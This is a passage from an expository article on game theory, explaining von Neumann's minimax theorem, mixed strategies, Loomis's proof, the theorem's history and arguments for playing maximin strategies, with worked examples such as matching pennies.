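# Minimax Theorems and Nash's Existence Theorem: What Optimal Play Means in Zero-Sum and General Games

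## Games, strategies and the problem of defining the best one

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. It applies to card games, auctions, military tactics and price competition between firms. Two existence theorems are fundamental to it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that when two players have directly opposed interests, each has a strategy that secures a fixed average result whatever the opponent does. John Nash's theorem covers any finite number of players, whose interests may conflict, coincide or partly overlap. Its conclusion is weaker. It states that there is at least one list of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

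The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the two-player problem in 1921. According to Nakayama, in *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games*, Borel studied an extended form of rock, paper, scissors and let the players choose at random, but did not arrive at the general theorem. Von Neumann proved it in 1928, and Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, finds the dates consistent with his claim that he worked independently of Borel. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. Nash proved his existence theorem for any number of players in a very short note, *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950), then set out the theory at length with a better proof in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951).

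### Players, plans and payoffs

Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which the difficulty behind both theorems appears. Two players, Row and Column, each hide a penny with heads or tails up, then reveal them at the same time. Row takes Column's penny if the coins match, and Column takes Row's if they differ. A payoff matrix records the payoffs in a table, with a row for each of Row's choices and a column for each of Column's. Each cell lists Row's payoff followed by Column's.

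| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, which makes the game zero-sum. Column's payoff is therefore the negative of Row's, so writers usually print only Row's. Row wants that number to be high and Column wants it to be low. Von Neumann, quoted by Kjeldsen, said it "is being tugged at from two sides". Each player controls only one of the two choices that determine it.

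The players choose simultaneously, meaning that neither knows the other's choice when making their own. The game would be the same if Row sealed a choice in an envelope on Monday and Column did so on Friday.

Most real games have several moves, and players learn things along the way. Von Neumann brought these games under the same scheme by enlarging what a player chooses. A pure strategy is a complete plan: it fixes what the player will do in every situation that could arise, given what the player would know at that point, and it leaves nothing to chance. Suppose Column may look at Row's coin before choosing. Row still has two pure strategies, but Column now has four, because a plan has to cover both things that Column might see. In Row's payoffs, the matrix becomes:

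| | Always heads | Always tails | Copy Row | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Once both players have a complete plan, they have nothing left to decide, so each could give their plan to a referee at the start without seeing the other's. A table of simultaneous choices can therefore represent chess as well as matching pennies, though the table may be enormous. A player who could face ten separate situations, with two options in each, has 1,024 pure strategies.

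Nash defined a finite game as a finite set of players, each with a finite set of pure strategies and a payoff function. The payoff function assigns a number to every strategy profile, which is a combination of one pure strategy for each player. He also assumed that the players act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions.

Von Neumann also removed chance events, such as dice rolls and card shuffles, from the description of a game. He merged them into a single chance event with known probabilities, then replaced the players' actual gains with their average gains, weighted by probability. He held that probability theory permits this. But a player who dislikes risk may have good reason to care about more than average winnings, so the step is sound only if the payoffs already reflect players' attitudes to risk.

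### Mixed strategies and what payoffs must measure

The same issue matters more when players deliberately use chance. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. Von Neumann imagined a player who fixes the probabilities, draws a numbered ticket from an urn with those probabilities, and plays the pure strategy with that number. A pure strategy is the special case in which one probability is 1 and the rest are 0.

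Let Row show heads with probability p and Column with probability q, and let the two draws be independent. The coins both show heads with probability pq and both show tails with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). In the remaining cases Row loses. Row's expected payoff is therefore

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) − p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If Row shows heads 70% of the time and Column 60%, Row gains 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 of a penny per round on average. For a larger matrix, aᵢⱼ is Row's payoff when Row plays strategy i and Column plays strategy j. If the players use these strategies with probabilities xᵢ and yⱼ, Row's expected payoff is the sum of xᵢyⱼaᵢⱼ over all cells. This sum is linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are fixed. Nash extended payoffs to mixed strategies in the same way for any number of players.

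Ranking strategies by expected payoff makes sense only if the payoffs reflect how the player feels about gambles. Amounts of money often don't. For example, someone who chooses £400 for certain over an even chance of £1,000 or nothing is not making a mistake, even though the gamble is worth £500 on average.

It is easy to construct payoffs that reflect such a preference. The worst outcome, nothing, is given the number 0, and the best, £1,000, the number 1. The number for £400 is the probability of winning £1,000 at which the person would be indifferent between the gamble and a certain £400. If that probability is 0.6, the even gamble's expected value of 0.5 is lower than the £400's value of 0.6, so the person's choice of the £400 maximises the expected payoff. Numbers of this kind are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Their main feature, according to Maschler, Solan and Zamir's *Utility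 theory*, is that they are linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, as the expected-payoff formula requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines expected utility theory as the view that a person's preferences order gambles by expected utility, or ought to. Where real preferences do not, the theorems need to be re-examined.

A ranking of outcomes would not be enough. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 10 rank three outcomes in the same order, but the middle outcome is exactly as good as an even chance of the other two under the first set and far worse than that chance under the second.

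Utilities can measure more than wealth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* lists winning and feeling guilty, alongside money, among the consequences that a player may evaluate. The zero point and unit of each player's scale are arbitrary, since adding a constant to all of a player's utilities or multiplying them by a positive number does not change the player's preferences between gambles. Payoffs therefore cannot be compared between people, so a payoff of 3 for Row and 2 for Column does not mean that Row is better off.

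This makes "zero-sum" a stricter condition than it looks. Players have strictly opposed interests when their utilities, on suitable scales, add up to zero, which requires them to rank gambles, as well as outcomes, in opposite orders. Suppose two people play a game for £100 that can also end in a draw. If both are cautious, both prefer a certain draw to an even chance of winning or losing £100. Their winnings add up to zero in every outcome, but because they share this preference, the game is not zero-sum in the sense the minimax theorem requires. Matching pennies avoids this problem because it has only two outcomes. Each player prefers winning to losing, so we can set the utilities of winning and losing at +1 and −1, however cautious the player is.

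### Best responses and dominated strategies

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the others. In matching pennies, Row's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where p and q are the probabilities that Row and Column show heads. Row's best response is therefore to always show heads if Column shows heads more than half the time, and to always show tails if Column shows heads less than half the time. If Column shows heads exactly half the time, Row's expected payoff is zero whatever Row does, so every strategy is a best response.

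Row does not need to randomise in any of these cases. The payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Some pure strategy is therefore always among the best responses. If mixing has a use, it must be something other than improving Row's payoff against an opponent whose behaviour Row already knows.

Sometimes a player can choose between strategies without knowing what the opponent will do. One strategy dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Nash pointed out that one need only check this against the others' pure strategies, because the expected payoff is linear in each player's mixed strategy. One of his examples has the following payoffs, with his Greek labels for the second player's choices.

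| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | −10, 10 |
| **b** | 10, −10 | −1, −1 |

Against α, the first player gets 10 from b and only 1 from a. Against β, the first player loses 1 with b and 10 with a. So b dominates a, and by the same reasoning β dominates α. Each player can choose a strategy without considering what the other will do, even though both would prefer the outcome in the top left corner.

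Weak dominance is a looser version of dominance in which one strategy never does worse than another and sometimes does better. By this standard, "do the opposite" is Column's best plan in the game where Column peeks, because it wins every time, while each of the other three plans loses against at least one of Row's choices.

Few games can be solved by dominance alone, but it can still narrow a problem down, because removing one player's dominated strategies may make some of another player's strategies dominated. Nash used this procedure, with some further argument, on a simplified poker game for three players to show that most of the possible kinds of bluff and call cannot be part of an equilibrium. He then had to solve a system of equations to find the four probabilities that were still unknown.

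### The circle in matching pennies

When no strategy dominates the rest, the best one depends on what the opponent does. That alone would be an ordinary problem of decision under uncertainty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a traveller must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one is exposed to falling rocks and one is full of cobras. The traveller can estimate the risk of death at perhaps 10% from the rocks and 20% from the cobras, and choose accordingly, because studying these dangers doesn't change them.

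Now suppose the traveller is a fugitive, and an armed pursuer on the far bank can wait at only one bridge. The safe bridge looks like the obvious choice, so the pursuer has a reason to wait there, which gives the fugitive a reason to go elsewhere. But the pursuer can repeat any reasoning the fugitive uses to pick the least expected bridge, and then wait at that bridge.

In matching pennies, this reasoning returns to its starting point after four steps. Suppose Row expects Column to show heads and so plans to show heads. Column foresees this and plans to show tails. Row foresees that and switches to tails, so Column switches to heads, which is what Row first expected. Further reasoning does not help because the fifth step repeats the first. In each of the matrix's four cells, the losing player would have won by turning over their coin, so no pair of pure strategies consists of best responses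 to each other.

The problem is logical as well as psychological. If someone proved that heads was the right choice for Row, Column could follow the same proof and show tails, making heads the worst choice for Row. Any recommendation to show a particular side therefore fails once the opponent knows it. Borel traced his interest in games to a similar question in Joseph Bertrand's work on baccarat. Bertrand had asked whether a player holding five should draw another card, and he specified whether the banker knew the player's habits. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the example of Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty, in which each man tries to guess where the other will leave the train. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* quotes their verdict that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train departs. Calculating that figure requires a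 definition of correct play for both men.

Von Neumann defined the best strategy as the one whose worst expected result is highest, which requires no forecast of the opponent. Nash looked for a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In matching pennies with only pure strategies, von Neumann's definition does not separate heads from tails, since each can lose a penny, and no cell of the matrix meets Nash's condition. If Row instead uses a mixed strategy and shows heads with probability p = ½, the factor 2p − 1 is zero, so Row's expected payoff is zero whatever Column does, even if Column knows how Row is choosing.

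## The minimax theorem for finite zero-sum games

In matching pennies, Row and Column can each secure an average payoff of zero by mixing heads and tails equally, so neither can expect more than zero against a careful opponent. More generally, von Neumann proved that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the highest average payoff Row can guarantee equals the lowest average to which Column can limit Row's payoff.

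### The advantage of choosing second

Suppose Row must announce a mixed strategy x before Column chooses. Column picks the reply y that makes Row's expected payoff, E(x, y), as low as possible. Row foresees this and announces the strategy for which that lowest payoff is highest. The result is the maximin value:

max over x of [ min over y of E(x, y) ].

This is Row's security level, the highest expected payoff that Row can guarantee whatever Column does. If Column has to announce first instead, Row makes the best reply, and Column chooses the strategy for which Row's best reply earns least. The result is the minimax value:

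min over y of [ max over x of E(x, y) ].

In each expression, the outer operation belongs to the player who commits first.

Calder (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem*, explains the relation between the two values as the advantage of seeing the other player's choice. Row does at least as well when replying to Column as when Column replies to Row, so the maximin value can't exceed the minimax value. To prove this, take any strategy x₀ for Row and any strategy y₀ for Column. Then

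min over y of E(x₀, y) ≤ E(x₀, y₀) ≤ max over x of E(x, y₀).

The left side does not depend on y₀, and the right side does not depend on x₀. The inequality therefore still holds when Row chooses x₀ to make the left side as large as possible and Column chooses y₀ to make the right side as small as possible. The left side is then the maximin value, and the right side is the minimax value.

In matching pennies with only pure strategies, the player who chooses second sees the other's coin and wins. Row loses a penny when choosing first and wins a penny when choosing second, so the maximin value is −1 and the minimax value is +1. When both players can mix, the second player sees only the opponent's probabilities, not the coin drawn. Both values are then zero, and choosing second gives no advantage.

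The gap does not close if only one player can mix. In an example of Calder's, Row chooses either −1 or 1, Column chooses any number from −1 to 1, and the payoff is the product of the two. This is matching pennies in which Row can't randomise. The maximin value is −1, but the minimax value is 0, because Column can choose 0. The values differ because Row's set of strategies is not convex. A convex set contains every weighted average of any two of its members, and Row's set has nothing between −1 and 1.

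### Saddle points and games like chess

A saddle point is a pair of strategies x\* and y\* for which

E(x, y\*) ≤ E(x\*, y\*) ≤ E(x\*, y) for every x and every y.

Row cannot raise the payoff by switching from x\*, and Column cannot lower it by switching from y\*, so each strategy is a best response to the other. If the players use only pure strategies, a saddle point is an entry in the matrix that is lowest in its row and highest in its column.

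If a game has a saddle point (x\*, y\*), its maximin and minimax values are equal. Row guarantees E(x\*, y\*) by playing x\*, so the maximin value is at least that number. Column concedes no more than E(x\*, y\*) by playing y\*, so the minimax value is at most that number. Since the maximin value cannot exceed the minimax value, both must equal E(x\*, y\*). Calder also proves the converse: if the two values are equal, any strategy that attains the maximin value forms a saddle point with any strategy that attains the minimax value.

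Some games, including all finite zero-sum games of perfect information, have a saddle point in pure strategies. In a game of perfect information, a player about to move knows everything that has happened so far. Chess is the standard example, and Kjeldsen lists Ernst Zermelo's 1913 analysis of it among the attempts before Borel to treat particular games mathematically.

The reasoning, called backward induction, starts from the end of the game. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two coins from a pile, and whoever takes the last coin wins. A player facing one or two coins wins at once. A player facing three loses, because either move leaves the opponent with one or two. A player facing four can take one and leave three, and so wins. Continuing this way, we find that the player to move loses if the number of coins is a multiple of three and wins otherwise.

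The same method works for any finite zero-sum game of perfect information. We label each final position with Row's payoff, then work backwards. A position where Row moves gets the highest label among the positions that can come next, and one where Column moves gets the lowest. A position where chance moves gets the average of the next positions' labels, weighted by their probabilities.

Let w be the label of the opening position. If Row always moves to a position with the highest available label, neither player's moves lower the label, and chance leaves it unchanged on average, so Row expects at least w. If Column always moves to a position with the lowest available label, Row expects at most w. The two plans form a saddle point, and neither player needs to randomise.

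In chess, the possible payoffs to White are +1, 0 and −1. Either White can force a win, or Black can force a win, or each can force at least a draw. The argument requires every game to end, and chess ensures this through its rules on repeated positions and on long stretches without a capture or pawn move. The argument does not show which of the three statements is true, because that would require working through the labels.

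Backward induction also solves the version of matching pennies in which Column sees Row's coin before moving. Column's plan "do the opposite" gives a saddle point with a payoff of −1 to Row. In the ordinary version, Column cannot tell whether Row has chosen heads or tails, so Column cannot choose a separate best move for each case, as backward induction requires.

### A game that needs mixed strategies

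*6.891 Games, Decision, and Computation* (Daskalakis, 2015) gives an example with two presidential candidates. Row can campaign on the economy or society, and Column can campaign on morality or tax cuts. Each payoff is the number of voters Row gains, in millions.

| | Column: morality | Column: tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: economy** | 3 | −1 |
| **Row: society** | −2 | 1 |

With pure strategies, Row's worst payoff is −1 from the economy and −2 from society, so the most Row can guarantee is −1. Column could concede as much as 3 with morality and 1 with tax cuts, so the least Column can hold Row to is 1. Because these two values differ, the game has no saddle point in pure strategies.

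Now let Row choose the economy with probability p. Row's expected payoff is

- 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 if Column chooses morality
- −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p if Column chooses tax cuts.

If Row announces p = ½, Row's payoff is ½ against morality and 0 against tax cuts, so Column chooses tax cuts and Row gets 0, which is already better than −1. As p rises, the payoff against morality rises and the payoff against tax cuts falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal. Setting 5p − 2 = 1 − 2p gives 7p = 3, so p = 3/7. Row's payoff is then 15/7 − 2 = 1/7 against morality and 1 − 6/7 = 1/7 against tax cuts, so Row can guarantee 1/7.

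Let Column choose morality with probability q. Row's expected payoff is

- 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1 from the economy
- −2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 3q from society.

Column wants to minimize the higher of these, and the minimum is again where they are equal. Setting 4q − 1 = 1 − 3q gives 7q = 2, so q = 2/7. Row then gets 8/7 − 1 = 1/7 from the economy and 1 − 6/7 = 1/7 from society, so Column can hold Row to at most 1/7.

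Row's guarantee and Column's limit are now the same number, although we calculated them separately. The formula for Row's expected payoff makes the saddle point visible:

E = 7pq − 2p − 3q + 1 = 7(p − 3/7)(q − 2/7) + 1/7.

If p = 3/7, the product is zero and Column's choice makes no difference. If q = 2/7, Row's choice makes none.

It may seem odd that Row chooses the economy less than half the time, since Row's largest payoff comes from it. If that payoff rose from 3 to 10, Row's payoffs against morality and tax cuts would be 12p − 2 and 1 − 2p. These are equal when p = 3/14, so Row would choose the economy half as often as before. This is because the larger payoff gives Column a stronger reason to avoid morality, and Row's mixture has to make Column's two options equally good for Column. Row still benefits, because the guaranteed payoff rises from 1/7 to 4/7.

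### The theorem and Loomis's proof

Von Neumann's theorem states that the gap closes in every finite two-player zero-sum game when both players can use mixed strategies:

max over x of [ min over y of E(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of E(x, y) ].

The common number is the value of the game.

Lynn Loomis published a short proof of the minimax theorem in 1946. Von Stengel (2023) reproduces it in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* and thinks it should be standard in textbooks. The proof uses induction on the size of the payoff matrix. It shows that the theorem holds for the smallest matrix, and that the theorem holds for any larger matrix if it holds for all smaller ones.

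Let Rᵢ(y) be Row's expected payoff from pure strategy i when Column plays y, and let Cⱼ(x) be Row's expected payoff from x when Column plays pure strategy j. Because a player always has a pure best response, we only need to check each mixed strategy against the opponent's pure strategies.

Let u be the maximin value and x a strategy that guarantees it. Let v be the minimax value and y a strategy that holds Row to it. Such strategies exist because the lowest of the Cⱼ(x) varies continuously with x, the highest of the Rᵢ(y) varies continuously with y, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum and minimum. So

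Cⱼ(x) ≥ u for every column j, and Rᵢ(y) ≤ v for every row i.

We know that u ≤ v and have to prove that u = v.

**The smallest matrix.** With one row and one column, the players have no choices to make. Both u and v equal the only entry.

For larger matrices, suppose first that every inequality is an equality, so Cⱼ(x) = u for every column and Rᵢ(y) = v for every row. E(x, y) is a weighted average of the Cⱼ(x), so it equals u. It is also a weighted average of the Rᵢ(y), so it equals v. Therefore u = v.

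**Larger matrices, when some row earns less than v.** Suppose Rₖ(y) < v for some row k. Some row must earn exactly v against y, so row k is not the only row. Deleting row k leaves a smaller matrix, for which the theorem holds by assumption. The smaller game therefore has a value, w, and Column has a strategy z that holds each remaining row to at most w.

Removing one of Row's options cannot raise the payoff Row can guarantee, so the smaller game has w ≤ u. Column can also hold Row to a payoff at least as low as in the original game, so w ≤ v.

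In fact w = v. To see why, suppose that w < v, and let Column play y with probability 1 − ε and z with probability ε, where ε is a small positive number. Each remaining row then earns at most

(1 − ε)v + εw,

which is less than v. The deleted row earns (1 − ε)Rₖ(y) + εRₖ(z). Since Rₖ(y) is less than v, this is also less than v if ε is small enough, even if Rₖ(z) is large. Column would then be holding every row below v. But v is the lowest limit that Column can impose, so this is impossible.

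So w = v. Since w ≤ u ≤ v, it follows that u = v.

**Larger matrices, when some column exceeds u.** If Cⱼ(x) > u for some column j, the same argument works with the players' roles exchanged. Deleting column j gives a smaller game whose value is at least v, because Column has lost an option. If that value were greater than u, Row could mix a little of an optimal strategy from the smaller game into x and guarantee more than u, which is impossible. So v ≤ u, and again u = v. This completes the proof.

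In the campaign game, every inequality is an equality. Suppose we give Row a third option, staying silent, which always pays 0. Against Column's mixture of 2/7 and 5/7, staying silent earns less than 1/7, so in the proof we delete it and return to the game we have already solved.

The proof depends on mixed strategies at the step where Column combines y with z. Column can do this because the set of mixed strategies is convex. With only pure strategies, Column would have to choose one or the other.

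Loomis's proof does not give an efficient way to find the strategies. Linear programming, which optimises a linear function subject to linear constraints, is better suited to this.

### What follows from the theorem

Each finite zero-sum game has only one value, v, because the maximin and minimax values are each a single number. A strategy that secures this value is called optimal, and a player may have many. Row's optimal strategies are maximin strategies, which guarantee Row at least v, and Column's are minimax strategies, which hold Row to at most v. Since Column's payoff is the negative of Row's, Column's minimax strategies also guarantee Column's own security level, −v, so they are maximin strategies from Column's side.

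Each player's optimal strategies form a convex set. If two strategies both earn Row at least v against every column, any weighted average of them does too. A small game from von Stengel shows what such a set can look like:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Row guarantees a payoff of 1 by choosing each row half the time. Column holds Row to 1 by always choosing left, by choosing middle and right half the time each, or by mixing these two strategies in any proportion. Column has no other optimal strategies, because Row could earn more than 1 by playing top if Column chose middle more often than right, or by playing bottom if Column chose right more often than middle.

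Any optimal strategy for Row forms a Nash equilibrium with any optimal strategy for Column. Suppose x guarantees Row at least v and y holds Row to at most v. If Row plays x and Column plays y, Row gets exactly v. Row cannot gain by switching, because y holds Row to at most v whatever Row plays, and Column cannot gain by switching, because x guarantees Row at least v whatever Column plays.

The reverse is also true. Let (x, y) be any equilibrium, and let e be Row's payoff in it. Since y is a best response to x, Column cannot push Row below e, so x guarantees e and e is at most the maximin value. Since x is a best response to y, Row cannot get more than e, so y holds Row to e and e is at least the minimax value. Therefore

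e ≤ maximin value ≤ minimax value ≤ e.

All four quantities are equal, so x and y are both optimal. The equilibria of a finite zero-sum game are exactly the pairs of maximin strategies. We did not assume that the maximin and minimax values are equal, so any proof that every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium also proves the minimax theorem.

Equilibria are therefore interchangeable. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) are equilibria, so are (x, y′) and (x′, y), and all four give Row the same payoff. Daskalakis labels this result "Anything Goes". Each player can choose any optimal strategy without knowing which one the other has picked. Games with partly shared interests often lack this property.

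If a row earns less than v against one of Column's optimal strategies, it has probability zero in every optimal strategy of Row's. No row earns more than v against that strategy of Column's, so giving this row positive probability would bring Row's average below v.

### How the proof changed

Borel at first expected the theorem to be false. According to Kjeldsen, Borel studied symmetric games, in which neither player has a built-in advantage, and asked whether a player could always find a mixture that secured an even result. He found that this was possible with three pure strategies in 1921 and with five in 1923, but still expected it to fail for larger numbers. By 1926 he considered the question open. Kjeldsen points out that Borel looked for a strategy to protect one player, whereas von Neumann considered both players' mixtures together, which led him to compare the maximin and minimax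 values.

Von Neumann's 1928 proof is much harder than Loomis's, partly because it covers a wider class of payoff functions. He replaced the maximum over all of Row's probabilities with a series of maxima over one probability at a time, and did the same for Column's minimum. He then only had to show that he could swap one maximum with one minimum, since repeating the swap would reverse the whole order.

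That left a problem in which each player chooses one number from an interval. For any number Row chooses, Column's best replies form an interval, and for each of those replies, Row's best replies also form an interval. Von Neumann linked each of Row's numbers to the interval of Row's best replies to Column's best replies. He then showed that at least one number lies in the interval linked to it. That number and a suitable reply by Column form a saddle point.

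To a modern reader this is a fixed-point argument. A fixed point is a point that a mapping sends to itself or, as here, to a set that contains it. Kuhn and Tucker (1958), in *John von Neumann's work in the theory of games and mathematical economics*, described the proof as explicitly based on extensions of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Kjeldsen quotes this description and disputes it. She found no mention of fixed points in the 1928 paper and no system of linear inequalities to solve, and she concludes that von Neumann recognised the connections to both only later.

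Her main evidence is von Neumann's 1937 paper on economic growth. In it, he turned a system of inequalities about prices and production into a saddle-point problem, then solved it with a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem. He described the problem as "oddly connected" with his earlier one about games, and noted that he had solved the earlier problem in a new way.

Von Neumann remembered it differently. In a 1953 note, he wrote that he had proved the theorem in 1928 "by observing its relation to the theory of fixed points". The French mathematician Jean Ville quotes the note in a 1955 account of his own career, which appears in translation as *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (Ville, 2009). Von Neumann was writing 25 years later, during a priority dispute, and his remarks in 1937 fit Kjeldsen's version better. But he could have had fixed points in mind in 1928 without mentioning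 them. There is no such conflict over convexity, since von Neumann credited that connection to Ville.

Ville came to the problem while writing up Borel's lectures on games of chance. He thought von Neumann's proof missed the real nature of the problem, and in 1938 he published his own, based on convex sets. Its main lemma concerns linear functions, but it also implies a result about games. Suppose that, whatever mixed strategy Column announces, Row can respond with a pure strategy that earns at least zero against it. Then Row has a single mixed strategy that earns at least zero against all of Column's mixed strategies, and so can avoid a loss even when choosing first.

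Morgenstern found Ville's proof by chance in a library while he and von Neumann were working on their book, and they adopted a similar approach. As Kjeldsen explains, their 1944 proof begins with the fact that, given a convex set spanned by finitely many points, any point either belongs to the set or lies on a plane that has the whole set on one side. They applied this to the origin and a set built from the columns of the payoff matrix. If the origin belongs to the set, Column has a mixed strategy that holds Row to zero or less. If it does not, Row has a mixed strategy that earns more than zero against every column.

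So the maximin value and the minimax value can never lie on opposite sides of zero. Subtracting the same number from every payoff lowers both values by that number, so no number can lie strictly between them, and they must be equal. *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem*, a later historical study, describes the central result of the 1944 proof as essentially a reformulation of Ville's.

These simpler proofs led the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet to argue in 1953 that von Neumann had "simply entered an open door", since the theorem followed easily from older results on linear inequalities. The tools did exist. Von Stengel derives the minimax theorem from a two-page proof about linear equations that Erich Stiemke published in 1915. Voorneveld (2024), in *Von Neumann's minimax theorem through Fourier-Motzkin elimination*, proves it using only a method for solving linear inequalities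 that Joseph Fourier had described for a specific problem in 1826. But von Neumann replied that the connection had been far from obvious, and the history supports him, since Borel had doubted the theorem and nobody found the simpler route until ten years after the first proof.

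## Reasons to play a maximin strategy in a zero-sum game

A maximin strategy guarantees a player the value of the game, but concluding that the player should use it requires a further premise. Someone with £100 can guarantee keeping it by refusing every bet, yet some bets are worth taking. Some writers base the further premise on caution, others on the danger that the opponent will work out the strategy, and others on what rational players know about each other.

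### The guarantee argument

Let v be the value of the game to Row. The simplest argument for a maximin strategy is:

1. Row wants the highest expected payoff, measured in utilities.
2. A maximin strategy earns Row at least v on average, whatever Column does.
3. Any other strategy earns less than v against some strategy of Column's.
4. Row should choose a strategy with the best guarantee.

Premises 2 and 3 follow from the definition of a maximin strategy and require no information about Column. The guarantee does require Row to randomize in private. In matching pennies, a Column who sees Row's coin before choosing will win. The guarantee also applies only to Row's average payoff, so a Row who mixes evenly in matching pennies still loses a penny in about half the rounds.

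Premise 4 is the contentious one, and it does not follow from premise 1. Expected utility theory ranks gambles with known probabilities, but the rules of a game give Row no probabilities for Column's choices. Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1994), in *A Neo² Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, credit McClennen with noticing this gap in 1976 and propose an axiom to fill it. The axiom requires that if two of Column's columns are replaced with a weighted average of them, Row likes the new game at least as much as the old one. In matching pennies, for example, an equal average makes every payoff zero, so Column loses all influence over the result. If two of Row's own rows are averaged instead, Row must not like the new game more.

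Together with more standard axioms, this implies that Row ranks games by their values. But Hart and colleagues warn that ranking games this way does not automatically justify maximin strategies. Row could agree beforehand that a game is worth v and still play a different strategy after assessing Column.

### Exploiting a biased opponent

Suppose Row has good evidence that Column shows heads 60% of the time. If Row shows heads with probability p, Row's expected payoff is 0.2(2p − 1).

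| Row's strategy | Average payoff against 60% heads | Guaranteed average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Heads half the time | 0 | 0 |
| Heads 75% of the time | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Always heads | +0.2 | −1 |

Over 100 rounds, Row can expect to win 20 pennies by always showing heads and nothing by mixing evenly. The even mix protects Row from Column's skill, but it also prevents Row from exploiting Column's mistakes.

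*Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982) treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. On this view, Row can assign a probability to Column's next choice, just as Row can to rain, and choose the best response. Kadane and Larkey found that the distinction between zero-sum and other games then seems unimportant, while the distinction between single and repeated play matters more than in conventional game theory. That makes sense, because Row calculates the best response in the same way whatever Column's payoffs are, and earlier rounds provide evidence about Column.

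Exploiting Column's habit is risky, though. Suppose Row thinks that Column either has the 60% habit, with probability r, or has set a trap and is about to show tails. Always showing heads then earns 0.2r − (1 − r) = 1.2r − 1, which is positive only if r is greater than 5/6. Ten rounds of bait cost Column two pennies on average, and Column wins them back with two rounds of tails. Row may also mistake chance for a habit, since a Column who mixes evenly will show at least 60 heads in 100 rounds about 3% of the time.

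These risks do not refute Kadane and Larkey, because Row can account for them when assigning probabilities to Column's next choice. They show how confident Row has to be in that forecast. A maximin strategy is itself a best response to the belief that Column will play optimally. It appeals most to a player who does not trust their own forecast.

### When the opponent can work out the strategy

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave another reason in their 1944 book. If there is a complete and convincing theory of how to play zero-sum games, an intelligent Column will know it too, and can use it to work out Row's probabilities, but not the result of the draw. A good strategy for Row must therefore remain good after Column has found it out.

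If Row shows heads 70% of the time and Column knows this, Column will always show tails, and Row will lose 0.4 of a penny per round on average. Once Column knows Row's strategy, Row is in the same position as a player who had to announce it first. Column will choose the reply that is worst for Row, so Row's best choice is a maximin strategy.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared the real game with two imaginary ones. In one, Column learns Row's strategy before choosing, and in the other, Row learns Column's. Row should do at least as well in the real game as when Column has this information, and no better than when Row has it. The minimax theorem shows that both imaginary games are worth v to Row, so the real game must be worth v too.

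This argument applies only to opponents who know the theory and expect Row to follow it. A Column who shows heads 60% of the time isn't following the theory and may not know it exists. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, trace the debate about naive opponents back at least to Daniel Ellsberg's 1956 article on the "reluctant duelist". The argument is also somewhat circular. If the right strategy depends on what Row believes about this particular opponent, Column cannot work it out from a general theory, so Row has less reason to fear that Column will predict it.

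### What rational players know about each other

We can also state the argument in terms of Column's rationality. Suppose Row is sure that Column will have correct beliefs about whatever strategy Row chooses and will play a best response to it. Then Row earns exactly v with a maximin strategy and less than v with any other, because every other strategy has a reply that holds Row below v, and Column will choose such a reply.

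The argument depends on the words "whatever strategy Row chooses". Suppose instead that Column expects Row to mix evenly in matching pennies and would not foresee a change. Every strategy is then a best response for Column. If Column also mixes evenly, Row can switch to always showing heads and still earn zero on average. If Column always shows heads, the same switch wins Row a penny per round.

If players' beliefs about each other can be wrong, rationality doesn't rule out any choice in matching pennies. Heads and tails are each a best response to some belief about the opponent, and neither is eliminated when the players also reason about each other's reasoning. This is why Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger's 1995 justification of equilibrium play requires players to know each other's beliefs as well as each other's rationality.

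In reply to Kadane and Larkey, John Harsanyi (1982) argued in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that the solutions of game theory describe rational action when all players expect each other to act rationally. Players who reject these solutions, he argued, ignore the information that their opponents are rational. He added that the solutions can help players form reasonable expectations even about opponents who are not fully rational. His reply is persuasive when Row is about to face an expert for the first time, but much less so after Column has played heads in 60% of a thousand rounds, because Row then knows something more specific about Column.

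In July 2026, Brandl and Brandt offered a justification that does not require players to know that their opponents are rational. They consider rules that pick out each player's plausible pure strategies, both in the original game and in every smaller game made by deleting some strategies. They impose two conditions on such a rule:

- **Rationality:** all of a player's plausible strategies are best responses to a single belief about the opponent.
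- **Inheritance:** plausible strategies remain plausible when we delete implausible ones.

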